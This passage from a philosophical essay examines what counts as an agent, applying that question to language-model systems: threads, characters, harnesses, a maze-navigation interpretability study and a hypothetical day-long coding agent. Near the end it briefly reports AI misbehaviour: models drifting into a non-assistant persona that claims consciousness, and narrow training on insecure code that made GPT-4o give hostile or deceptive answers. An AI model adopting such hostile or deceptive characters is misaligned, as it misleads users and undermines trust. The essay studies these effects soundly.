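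*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of "functional agency" on the same criterion. The definition is "functional" because it concerns what a system does, not whether it has experiences.

### Fixed policies and the processes that made them

If an engineer connects a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater, the thermostat chills the room further when the temperature drops. It doesn't adapt to the change, so it isn't an agent by this criterion. But its designers would have designed it differently if they had known about the air conditioner, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent.

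They say the same about most trained programs. The frozen Q-learning program can't adapt if the reward moves, but its training process would have produced a different policy in a different maze, so the agent is the program together with its training process. They regard this as a discovery because it explains where simple systems get their apparent goals.

Treating a thermostat and its creation process as one system helps explain why the thermostat suits its job, but it stretches the word "agent". A reader of the online summary of *Discovering Agents* objected that people ordinarily think of agents as physical things, while a thermostat with its creation process is a stretch of history. If including the creators were always allowed, a hammer would also be part of an agent, since its makers would have shaped it differently for different nails. This would show only that toolmakers have goals,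 which we already knew. The result is more informative for a trained network, because no person chose its policy.

A frozen language model might pass the test on its own through in-context learning, if it changed its moves once its context showed that "left" now meant right. Kenton and colleagues say only that a learned policy will not be an agent "in general", which allows for such exceptions. Researchers therefore have to check case by case whether a model passes alone or only together with its training process, by changing what its outputs do while keeping its parameters fixed.

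Adapting well to many such changes also reveals something about what a system takes the world to be like. Levine explains a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt with a doctor who must choose between two treatments. A hidden condition determines which one works, and the experimenter sets the probability α that a patient has it. Suppose treatment A cures a fraction a of patients with the condition and none of the others, while treatment B cures a fraction b of those without it and none of the rest. Someone who wants to cure as many patients as possible will switch from B to A when

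α × a = (1 − α) × b

If the doctor switches at α = 0.25, then a = 3b, so they must be treating A as three times as effective for its patients as B is for its own. Richens and Everitt showed that, under certain conditions, repeating this procedure can extract an approximate causal model of everything relevant to the goal, and that the model is exact if the choices are perfect. The theorem doesn't imply that the system stores such a model.

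This inference works only because we assumed the doctor's goal. A doctor who thought the treatments equally effective, but cared three times as much about curing patients with the condition, would switch at the same point. As Levine notes, behaviour can't reveal both a goal and a model of the world without further assumptions. So we can use these methods to detect that a system adapts before anyone has settled what it believes, but not always to determine what it wants.

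### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. They compare two ways of describing a system. A device follows a rule from inputs to outputs, while an agent chooses actions that serve a goal. If both descriptions are equally plausible at the outset, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

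Each probability on the right is an average over many hypotheses. For agents, it is the sum over possible goals u of w(u) × P(behaviour | u), where w(u) is the weight given to u beforehand. For devices, it is the same kind of sum over rules. The agents can make mistakes, choosing the best action with probability 1 − ε and another action otherwise.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moved around a small grid containing walls and four balloons. The possible goals were to reach the red, green, blue or magenta balloon. A device could respond only to its last move and the square in front of it. With four possible last moves and six kinds of square, there were 24 contexts and about 10¹⁴ different rules. The scores below are negative logarithms of the probability of the path, so lower is better.

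| Path | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

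For the path to the magenta balloon, the gap of about 6.9 makes an agent roughly 940 times as likely as a device. The blue path is clumsy, but no simple rule would have led to such an awkward destination. Another path headed for one balloon, then turned towards a different one. Orseau and colleagues could still classify it as an agent's if they allowed occasional changes of goal, but it looked more like a device's if they assumed a single fixed goal.

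The method answers Shah's objection by limiting which goals it considers. If the list had included goals of the form "follow exactly this path", every path would have had a perfect explanation. In their general theory, Orseau and colleagues can give less weight to goals with longer descriptions, so that a goal tailored to the behaviour is penalised as much as a list of the behaviour itself. They also accept that the result depends on the observer's assumptions, which is why their subtitle includes the word "relative".

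Orseau and colleagues' test can disagree with Kenton and colleagues'. The part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves could play well without searching ahead. Describing it as a device would take a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short, so Orseau and colleagues find the intentional description natural. But the network would not adapt if someone reversed the rules of Go, so it would fail Kenton and colleagues' test. Kenton and colleagues also object that comparing descriptions considers only what a system actually does, so it might mistake something accidentally perfect, like the rock in the pipe, for an agent. They add that the comparison reveals little about a system that makes only one simple choice, because describing the choice itself is as short as describing any goal.

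### How much a goal helps with prediction

A system may pursue a goal only weakly, and a verdict of "agent" or "device" hides this. In 2024 Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a measure of goal-directedness based on how well a supposed utility function predicts what a system does. For a single choice among n actions, the predictive gain is

G = average of [log₂ P(a | s, U) − log₂ (1/n)]

Here P(a | s, U) is the probability that a predictor assuming goal U assigns to action a in situation s, and 1/n is the probability of choosing a by blind guess. The predictor assigns higher probabilities to better actions, and how much higher depends on what fits the system best. The average is over the system's actual behavior.

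Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right. If it always walks towards the cheese, the predictor gives each choice a probability of 1 and the gain is 1 bit. If it does so 90 per cent of the time, the gain is

0.9 × log₂ (0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂ (0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

If it goes towards the cheese only half the time, the gain is zero. The goal then predicts no better than a coin.

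This is an attractive way to make Dennett's idea precise, since it measures how useful the attribution is. But it has the same problem with invented utility functions. A function that rewards a system for whatever it does predicts its behavior perfectly, so we have to decide which goals to consider, such as those that concern only the cheese. The highest possible score also rises with the number of available actions, so 1 bit is the maximum for a choice between two actions but only a quarter of the maximum for a choice among sixteen.

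A low score on a test of goal-directedness might reflect inability instead of a lack of purpose. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 measure that allows for this by judging a model relative to its abilities at the task. The measure's developers found that a model's goal-directedness differed from its performance and was similar across tasks. If a model can stack blocks and estimate their heights, but fails to do both when a job requires it, lack of skill is a poor explanation for the failure.

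### Whether agency depends on a frame

All these tests require someone to choose what to measure. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable. They start from conditions close to Barandiaran's and claim that each depends on a choice that nothing in the system dictates:

- **Boundary.** The physicist Niels Bohr described a person holding a stick, which can be part of the body that explores or part of the world it explores. Similarly, a learning program might include its random number generator and its whole network, or only the last few layers.
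- **Source of action.** A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it seems not to act, while a bird flapping its wings does. But the causal method for telling them apart starts from a list of variables, and a different list can give a different answer.
- **Goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Some further principle has to rule these out.
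- **Adaptivity.** A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, which looks adaptive. It also always gives the same output for the same input, which doesn't.

Abel and colleagues call a set of these four choices a reference frame and conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to such a frame. They argue for this philosophically and leave a mathematical definition of frames and a proof to later work.

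*Discovering Agents* gives a realistic example of the second point. Some learning programs have two parts, an actor that picks actions and a critic that estimates how much reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues' method identifies these as two agents. The actor's goal is a high score from the critic, and the critic's goal is to match the actual reward. If a modeller treats the actor's choice as an ordinary event, the diagram wrongly suggests that the program isn't trying to influence the reward. But the reader who objected to the talk of creation processes modelled a textbook version of such a program and thought it was best described as one agent, with the critic as part of how it decides. Kenton and colleagues themselves say that what counts as a decision depends on the variables in the model.

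Agency can be relative to a frame and still be real, as speed is. A passenger can be still relative to the train and moving relative to the track, but whether the train hits the buffers doesn't depend on the frame. Likewise, once we have said whether "the thermostat" includes its designers, we can rewire the heater and see what happens, and people who started with different intuitions will agree about the result. A relation also doesn't need an observer, since one mountain can be higher than another on an uninhabited planet.

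The comparison with speed is limited because physicists have exact rules for converting speeds between frames, and nobody has such rules for agency. So Abel and colleagues have not shown that frames of agency are equally good, and their word "arbitrary" is too strong. Two boundaries can be plausible without every boundary being plausible. We could group a mouse's left half with the cheese, but the resulting object would have no policy that helped to predict anything. Abel and colleagues mention predictive and explanatory power as one possible way to choose among frames, and ask for research on such principles.

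Their argument also moves rather quickly from how we measure agency to what it is. Doctors have to choose a threshold before they can diagnose high blood pressure, but the patient's blood pressure doesn't depend on the threshold. Some choices in a frame likewise seem to affect only how we classify a system. Others, such as whether to include the training process, pick out different systems, which unsurprisingly have different properties.

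It is therefore best to treat agency as relational in borderline cases, and to check how much the classification depends on the choice of boundary, variables and goals. Almost any sensible choice makes an adult human an agent and a stone a non-agent, but the thermostat's classification changes when we include its designers. Anyone who reports that a program is or isn't an agent should say which variables they used, just as an engineer who reports a speed says what it is relative to.

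### A language model in a maze

Arghal and colleagues tested a language-model agent by studying both its behaviour and its internal workings. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, a text map showing the whole of a grid. The model had to move a marker to a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and from completely open to mazes without loops. For each combination of size and wall density, the model attempted ten grids, ten times each.

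The model's moves became less accurate as the grids became harder. On average, 97 per cent of its moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 79 per cent on the largest. It made no mistakes in open grids, but only two-thirds of its moves were optimal in the densest mazes. Reflecting, rotating or transposing a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its accuracy. This suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to accidental features of the layout.

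In a further test, a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the model picked it up in only 17 per cent of attempts. This comes close to what Kenton and colleagues look for, because the model mostly stopped collecting the key when doing so no longer helped. However, the two maps also looked different, so a habit of fetching keys whenever there is a door would produce much the same result.

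Three-quarters of the model's mistakes on those grids were still moves towards the useless key. In another grid, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key 67 per cent of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than when there was no key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. If so, what it learned in training was interfering with its pursuit of the goal it had been given.

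They then trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's activations. The best probe identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly, and up to 76 per cent on 11 by 11 grids. It usually placed the marker and the goal within two steps of their true positions, but it often gave several neighbouring squares the same label and was poor at locating walls. A simpler, linear probe identified only 39 per cent of the squares on the 11 by 11 grids. The activations therefore seem to encode the map imprecisely and in a form that is hard to decode.

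Arghal and colleagues could then check whether the model's mistakes made sense given its own picture of the grid. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the reconstructed one. These matches suggest that the errors came from a faulty picture instead of a lack of purpose, but some must be coincidences, because in an open area two of the four possible moves are often equally good. The real map also generally predicted the model's moves better than the reconstructed one did. Arghal and colleagues got a better fit by allowing several possible positions for the marker and the goal, though this also makes it easier for any move to count as right.

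Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 42 per cent of the time before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66 per cent afterwards. Its accuracy fell quickly for longer plans. Before the reasoning, it got the first five moves right in about 7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because successive moves across a grid tend to go in the same direction. After the reasoning, the probes recovered the next move better but the map and the longer plans less well, perhaps because the model was focusing more narrowly on its next step.

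The evidence is weakest on causation. When Li and colleagues edited Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board, its moves changed to match. Arghal and colleagues could change the moves of the model they studied only by altering every layer at once, either where the model read the map or just before it gave its answer. Changing a single layer at the points where their probes had found the information had no effect. They describe these experiments as preliminary and say a causal link has yet to be established. A realist about beliefs would want that link before saying that the model moved as it did because of where it believed the goal was.

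The study also covers only one model and one kind of task, with the whole map visible. When Arghal and colleagues tried hiding parts of the grid until the marker came near, the model retraced its steps needlessly, bumped into walls and walked into dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, also backtracked and revisited dead ends. Its written reasoning focused on the current position and hardly mentioned earlier moves, even though its input included them. Arghal and colleagues attributed this to a lack of training on similar problems. They left hidden maps out of the main study because they could not tell whether a wandering model lacked the skill to reach the goal or was not really pursuing it.

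## What could be the agent in a language-model system

When the language model in Arghal and colleagues' maze picked up a useless key, the agent might have been the set of parameters OpenAI released, a copy of the model the researchers ran, or a single attempt at the maze, with its own sequence of moves. The distinction matters because one conversation may have a stable goal while the same parameters support thousands of other conversations with conflicting goals.

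*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) notes that the word "I" in a chatbot's output may refer to a model, a service, a character, a session or a conversational role. The word therefore doesn't settle which of these, if any, is the agent. The user sees one name and one column of text, but several models, stored memories and safety filters may have produced that text. Congdon finds the question of where the thing we talk to physically exists interesting but a dead end. It may have no single answer, but the candidates differ in what they can do, and therefore in which conditions for agency they meet.

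### Seven candidates

- The trained parameters are the same in every copy of the model.
- One computation of the next word takes the text so far and gives a probability to each possible continuation. Engineers call it a forward pass.
- A running copy is a particular machine, or group of machines, using the parameters over some period.
- A thread is the sequence of computations tied together by one conversation or task record, whichever machines run them.
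- The character is the person-like figure that the text presents, such as a helpful assistant or a pirate.
- The model with its memory and tools is what engineers usually mean by an agent. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe it as a language model plus a "harness", the code that writes the model's prompts, calls tools, keeps track of the task and repeats the cycle without a person guiding each step.
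- Several such systems may work together, as when one agent hands parts of a job to others.

### Chalmers's argument for threads

Chalmers argues that people who talk to a language model are talking to a virtual entity bound to a thread. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) lists his five requirements for such an interlocutor. It must really process the inputs and outputs it seems to process, and last through the conversation. Its apparent beliefs and desires must fit together, and they must be the ones we attribute to it in theory. It must be a single unified system.

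He then eliminates candidates roughly as follows:

1. The parameters define an abstract function, which does not change during a conversation and behaves very differently from one conversation to another.
2. A running copy often doesn't last through the conversation, because New York may process one message and Texas the next. The same machine may also handle many conversations at once.
3. This leaves the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the machines are. Chalmers calls this a virtual instance.
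4. A service may switch models partway through, for example from a standard model to one that reasons at length. The conversation carries on, so the interlocutor is the whole thread, in which each virtual instance takes over the record from the one before.

Jonathan Birch argued in 2025 that nothing lasts through a conversation with a language model. Each step is a separate event, perhaps in a different data centre, and only a written transcript connects them. He thinks a transcript is far too little for the psychological continuity that makes someone the same person over time, and he calls the lasting interlocutor an illusion. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* replies that the scattered hardware rules out a lasting interlocutor only on a physical criterion of identity, which is one theory among several.

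Beckmann and Butlin reply that Birch overlooks the information passed between steps. As a model processes each word, it stores numbers that later computations can look up, some to index the information and others to carry it. Llama 3 70B stores 8 sets of these numbers in each of its 80 layers, so the computation that follows 100 words draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 connections to earlier words. Some of these connections carry something like an intention, as when Claude planned its rhymes. After a line ending in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" steered the next line towards that word.

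Beckmann and Butlin use the same facts to argue against Chalmers. One model can't use the numbers another has stored, so after a switch the new model has to process the transcript from the beginning and compute its own. If the switch came after the words "His hunger", the new model might aim for "habit" instead of "rabbit". They conclude that the conversation then contains two minds in succession. Moving the same model to another machine usually means recomputing the numbers too, but the results are almost identical.

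The disagreement depends largely on how much weight to give Chalmers's requirement that the interlocutor last through the conversation. For agency, it also matters what a switch between models interrupts. A mechanic who takes over a half-finished repair from a colleague's notes can complete the colleague's plan, but we would still count two mechanics. Switching models in the middle of the rhyme loses a plan that existed only in the first model's activations. If the plan is in the transcript, much more survives. So a thread has causal unity across a change of model only to the extent that the transcript contains what was guiding the work.

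### Characters as real patterns

In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) argue that characters can have minds. They rely on Dennett's view that a pattern is real if describing it is more efficient than listing every physical detail. In the Game of Life, a simple computer simulation, a shape called a glider crosses a grid whose squares only switch on and off. Following the glider is a much easier way to predict what happens than calculating every square.

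Keeling and Street begin with a case in which this reasoning fails. Roberta and Callum are playing Dungeons & Dragons as a ruthless queen and a bard. Roberta can predict what Callum will say next by asking what the bard wants, so the bard seems to pass Dennett's test. But Keeling and Street deny that the bard has a mind. We can predict the game just as well by assuming only Roberta's and Callum's minds as by adding minds for the queen and the bard, and the two players' minds also explain what happens when a player breaks character to argue about the rules.

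With a chatbot, either the model has a mind and is playing the character, the user is imagining the character's mind, or the character has a mind of its own. Keeling and Street reject the first possibility because several models may produce one character, and because a model outside its usual dialogues shows no unified psychology. The second would make the character like Wilson, the volleyball that a stranded man befriends in the film *Cast Away*. If two people independently guessed what Wilson wanted, nothing the ball did would bring their guesses together, but a chatbot's replies would lead both people to correct their guesses in the same way. Keeling and Street conclude that the character plausibly has a mind, if Dennett is right about what minds are. The character can also survive a change of model, as the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride* survives when a new man takes over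 the role.

The comparison with Wilson is a good answer to the claim that users imagine everything, but the list of possibilities leaves out the thread. Suppose a chatbot playing a pirate drops the accent to warn the user about a dangerous dose of medicine. A thread that aims to help the user explains both the accent and the warning, just as Callum's wishes explain both the bard and the interruptions. Keeling and Street accept that a thin role like the pirate may need no psychological explanation, and their main example is the richer assistant. But in most conversations, we would predict the same behaviour whether we attributed it to the assistant or to the thread, so the success of those predictions doesn't favour the character over the thread.

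Their account also places the character in the exchange between the model and a user, or between the model and another model. This fits conversation better than work the model does alone. If a coding agent deletes a file while its user is asleep, the user is not helping to sustain the character, and the agent receives only error messages in response.

Research on models' internal activations gives some independent support for treating characters as candidate agents. Beckmann and Butlin describe a 2026 study in which three models each played 275 roles while researchers recorded their activations. In one model, four dimensions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation between roles. In all three, the main dimension ran from assistant-like roles, such as librarian, to fantastical ones, such as ghost. During a long conversation about its own experience, one model's activations drifted away from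 the assistant end, and its replies began to include claims that it was conscious. These claims stopped when the researchers held its activations near the assistant end.

Beckmann and Butlin then edited only the stored numbers for the model's own past replies in such a conversation. They asked "who are you?" ten times with and without the edit. Every answer described the model as a "ghost in the machine" without the edit and as a language model with it. The experiment is small and preliminary, but it suggests that a character persists partly because the model draws on its own earlier states.

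One could identify a mind with the part of a conversation in which one character is active, or with the mechanisms that produce that character in every conversation. On the second view, a user who lost their account and got the model to produce the same character again would have recovered their old companion. However, the character's appearances in different conversations would share no memories, and could have contradictory beliefs if different users had told them different stories.

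An agent can change character and still be the same agent. Phineas Gage was a nineteenth-century railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his brain. Acquaintances said he was "no longer Gage", but we normally think he was the same man after the accident. He kept his memories, and a thread similarly keeps its record when its character changes. Beckmann and Butlin find the comparison reasonable but think that bodily continuity may matter more for humans. For agency, memories matter at least as much as the body, because they let Gage finish what he had begun before the accident.

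### The conditions applied to each candidate

The entries below assume a current model whose parameters stay fixed while people use it. The term "belief-like states" leaves open whether these states are real beliefs or only quasi-beliefs.

| Candidate | Belief-like states | Causal unity | Consistency of purpose | Decision | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained parameters | Only potential: stored information has no effect until a computation uses it | No: stored numbers don't exchange information by themselves | No: they support opposed aims in different conversations | No: they don't select anything until they run | Past only: training shaped them, but they are now fixed |
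| One computation of the next word | Yes, briefly: activations can represent facts | Yes, for one word: the layers produce the probabilities together | Too short to tell: it ends before it could undo anything | At most partly: it can represent options, but another step picks the word | No: it ends before any result comes back |
| Running copy on a machine | Yes, but mixed: it may hold the states of many conversations | Weak: the conversations share chips but not what they have found out | No: it may serve users who want opposite things | Only within each conversation, because options in one don't compete with options in another | No: results from one conversation don't improve the next |
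| Thread | Yes: information from early on guides later words | Mostly: the record and stored activations link its steps, but a change of model replaces the activations | Partly: a goal can last through a task, but pressure can change the character | Yes, when expected outcomes determine which option it takes | Yes, within the conversation: earlier results can improve later outputs |
| Character | Yes for instrumentalists: beliefs help predict what it will say | Borrowed: the thread's computations connect its words | High, partly by definition: a sudden change of values may count as a new character | Doubtful: its values help explain a choice, but the thread compares the options | Limited: it can remember and adapt, but a large change may end it |
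| Model with memory and tools | Yes: both notes and activations guide its actions | Yes, as long as saved information reaches the steps that need it | Partly: a saved plan helps if the model treats it as settled | Yes, when it compares actions and carries out the one it selects | Yes: saved discoveries can improve work in later threads |
| Several systems together | Possibly: a shared record can guide them all | Varies: it depends on what they exchange and who can use it | Weak without coordination: one may undo another's work | Yes, if they combine their findings to select one action | Yes, if one system's results change what the others do |

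These entries describe what each candidate can do in favourable conditions. For example, a thread that only copies an address has nothing to decide, and a system with a notes file learns nothing from the file if the model never opens it.

A single computation has some features of an agent, since its states can represent the world and its layers work together closely. But it can't find out the effects of the word it produces, so any action that needs correction has to belong to a longer process. The character's high score for consistency should count for less, because if we count a new character whenever the values change, no character can ever have inconsistent values. The system that produces the characters may still keep undoing its own work.

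### A coding agent that runs for a day

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to make a photo program start faster. The program has to run on an old phone with 100 megabytes to spare. The model can take in 100,000 words at once. The job adds 20,000 words of commands, results and reasoning to the model's record every hour, so the record is full after five hours. The harness then has the model summarise it in 2,000 words, and the work continues from the summary. This happens four times in 24 hours.

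For the first five hours the agent is well unified, because anything in the record can affect the next command, including the user's remark about the phone. At ten o'clock the agent rejects a cache because it would need 200 megabytes.

At two o'clock the first summary replaces the record. The model now computes its activations from the summary, so it loses anything that was only in the old text, however much that had influenced the morning's work. If the summary leaves out the phone's memory limit, which was the reason for not adding the cache, the agent may reverse its own decision and add the cache at three, even though its parameters and official goal haven't changed. If each summary has a 0.9 chance of keeping a particular detail, the chance that all four keep it is only 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66.

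The notes file can repair this break. If the agent wrote "no cache, the phone has only 100 MB" at ten o'clock, that note stays intact however many times the model summarises the record. The note still has to be in the prompt when the model next considers a cache, so a harness that adds the notes to every prompt is more reliable than one that depends on the model to check the file. The harness then supplies the unity, but it is part of the system all day, unlike a user who steps in to forbid reversals.

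Suppose a language-model agent delegates work to three copies of itself. One rewrites the code that loads images, another writes tests, and the third looks for slow functions. They have the same parameters and will probably judge many things alike, but each has a new thread containing only its instructions. If the first copy discovers that a library fails on empty image files, the copy writing tests can't use this discovery until it receives a message about it. Until then, the copies are no more a single agent than copies of a chess program playing separate games.

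When the copies report back, the main thread can use all three reports to decide which changes to keep. The copies then resemble machines that divide up the search for one chess move. But the reports may leave out things the copies noticed. The copies can also work against each other. If one saves memory and another uses more of it to gain speed, each copy's own edits may be consistent while the group makes no progress.

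The best candidate for what worked on the program all day is the model together with its memory and tools. No single machine or continuous set of stored activations did the whole day's work. The same polite assistant may have appeared in every message, but its politeness would not have prevented the mistake about the cache. The copies are part of the system to the extent that their discoveries affect what it does, so the system can grow in the evening and shrink again when they finish.

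### Reasons for denying that these systems are agents

In 2024 Barandiaran and Lola Almendros applied the conditions of individuality, normativity and asymmetry to language models and concluded that the models are not autonomous agents. They argued that a language model doesn't produce itself through its own activity or generate its own norms, and that it is not fully the source of its exchanges with its environment. The last reason is weaker for a language-model system that works all day, since most of its exchanges begin with its own commands.

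The other two reasons still apply in late 2026. The coding agent can restart a crashed program, but its chips and parameters would still exist if it did nothing, and its main goal came from the user. The notes file is a little like the self-sustaining habits that Barandiaran and colleagues accept in place of biological processes, because the agent maintains the notes and the notes keep the agent on task. But if the agent stopped maintaining them, only its work on the task would get worse. Working for longer doesn't bring a system closer to producing itself, so people who accept these biological conditions have no reason to change their verdict. People who reject the conditions can still use them to describe how such a system differs from a bacterium.

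In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) propose a threshold for agency that doesn't require life, consciousness or mental states. An agent's actions and goals must depend on, and in turn change, three things: its accessible history (what it has learned and achieved as an individual), its adaptive repertoire (the ways it can interact with the world) and its external environment. The agent must also develop new goals while pursuing its original ones. For instance, a capuchin monkey that learns to crack open food with a stone may then set out to crack open other objects.

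Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded that the language models of the time were not yet agents. The residents of the simulated town Smallville came close because their memories shaped their plans, and van Lier and Muñoz-Gil allow that these residents might be genuine agents within the simulation. But the residents sometimes retrieved the wrong memory, and their world was closed. Coscientist, a 2023 system that used GPT-4 to plan and run chemistry experiments, could act in a real laboratory. But it had a fixed set of four modules, and it returned to its initial state after each experiment, so it had no history of its own.

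Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil thought that combining the two designs might produce an agent, and that systems meeting their conditions might already exist by the time their paper appeared. The day-long coding agent meets many of these conditions. Its notes give it a history, and if it writes a script to measure memory use and runs it again later, it has added to its repertoire. After finding the faulty library, it may set itself the goal of replacing it. This goal serves the user's, but the monkey's new goals also grew out of an existing one, its search for food.

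Van Duijn and colleagues list explicit memory management, further training and the compression of long inputs among the standard ways to give such systems a memory. The negative verdict therefore no longer holds for every language-model agent, though it still holds for one that starts each job with a blank record and a fixed set of tools. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also objected that people prescribe what chatbots should learn, which is still largely true of training. But parents and schools also prescribe much of what children learn, so this objection alone can't rule out agency.

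Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that language-model agents have trouble meeting any account of agency because they lack a stable identity. They think that an agent must be:

- identifiable, so that an observer can tell it apart from its environment and from other agents;
- continuous during a single run;
- persistent across separate runs;
- consistent, without contradictions in how it is described or between its aims and its actions.

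They trace the trouble to four features of language models. A model stores nothing between calls, picks its words partly at random, reacts strongly to small changes in wording and deals with the world only through text. If someone calls a model once and keeps no record, there is only a question and an answer, and it is hard to distinguish an agent from the model or the prompt. Keeping a record helps, but what the agent remembers then depends on how someone summarised or cut the text.

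This is a good argument against treating the parameters or a single computation as the agent. It is weaker against threads, because the record and the stored activations make later steps depend on earlier ones. Random choice of words is compatible with a stable aim, since the coding agent can phrase its refusal to add a cache in many ways. Contact through text also counts as contact, since the agent learns about the program from error messages much as a pilot learns about the weather from instruments.

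The sensitivity to wording remains a problem. According to Beckmann and Butlin, a model doesn't abandon its assistant character spontaneously, but sustained conversation can make it do so, and suitable examples can produce a hostile character without further training. Narrow training can also produce a hostile character. In 2025 researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it then gave hostile or deceptive answers to half of their unrelated test questions. The same training with secure code produced no such answers. A record also doesn't guarantee continuity. In the hidden mazes, the stronger model returned to dead ends listed in its input.

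An agent that completes a long repair must have had some continuity, one of Perrier and Bennett's conditions, because its last steps depended on what it found out earlier. But its success doesn't establish persistence, another of their conditions, since it may know nothing about the repair the next day. Tests of task length also don't show how long the agent itself kept to a plan, because they commonly measure a task by the time a skilled person would need.

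Perrier and Bennett want developers to measure identity before, during and after deployment. For the coding agent, a researcher could interrupt the job just after a summary and check whether the agent still rejected the cache for the same reason. The researcher could then give the job to a new thread, once with the notes file and once without it. If the agent rejected the cache only when it had the notes, its persistence would depend on the file, and anyone who edited the file could change what the agent was trying to do.
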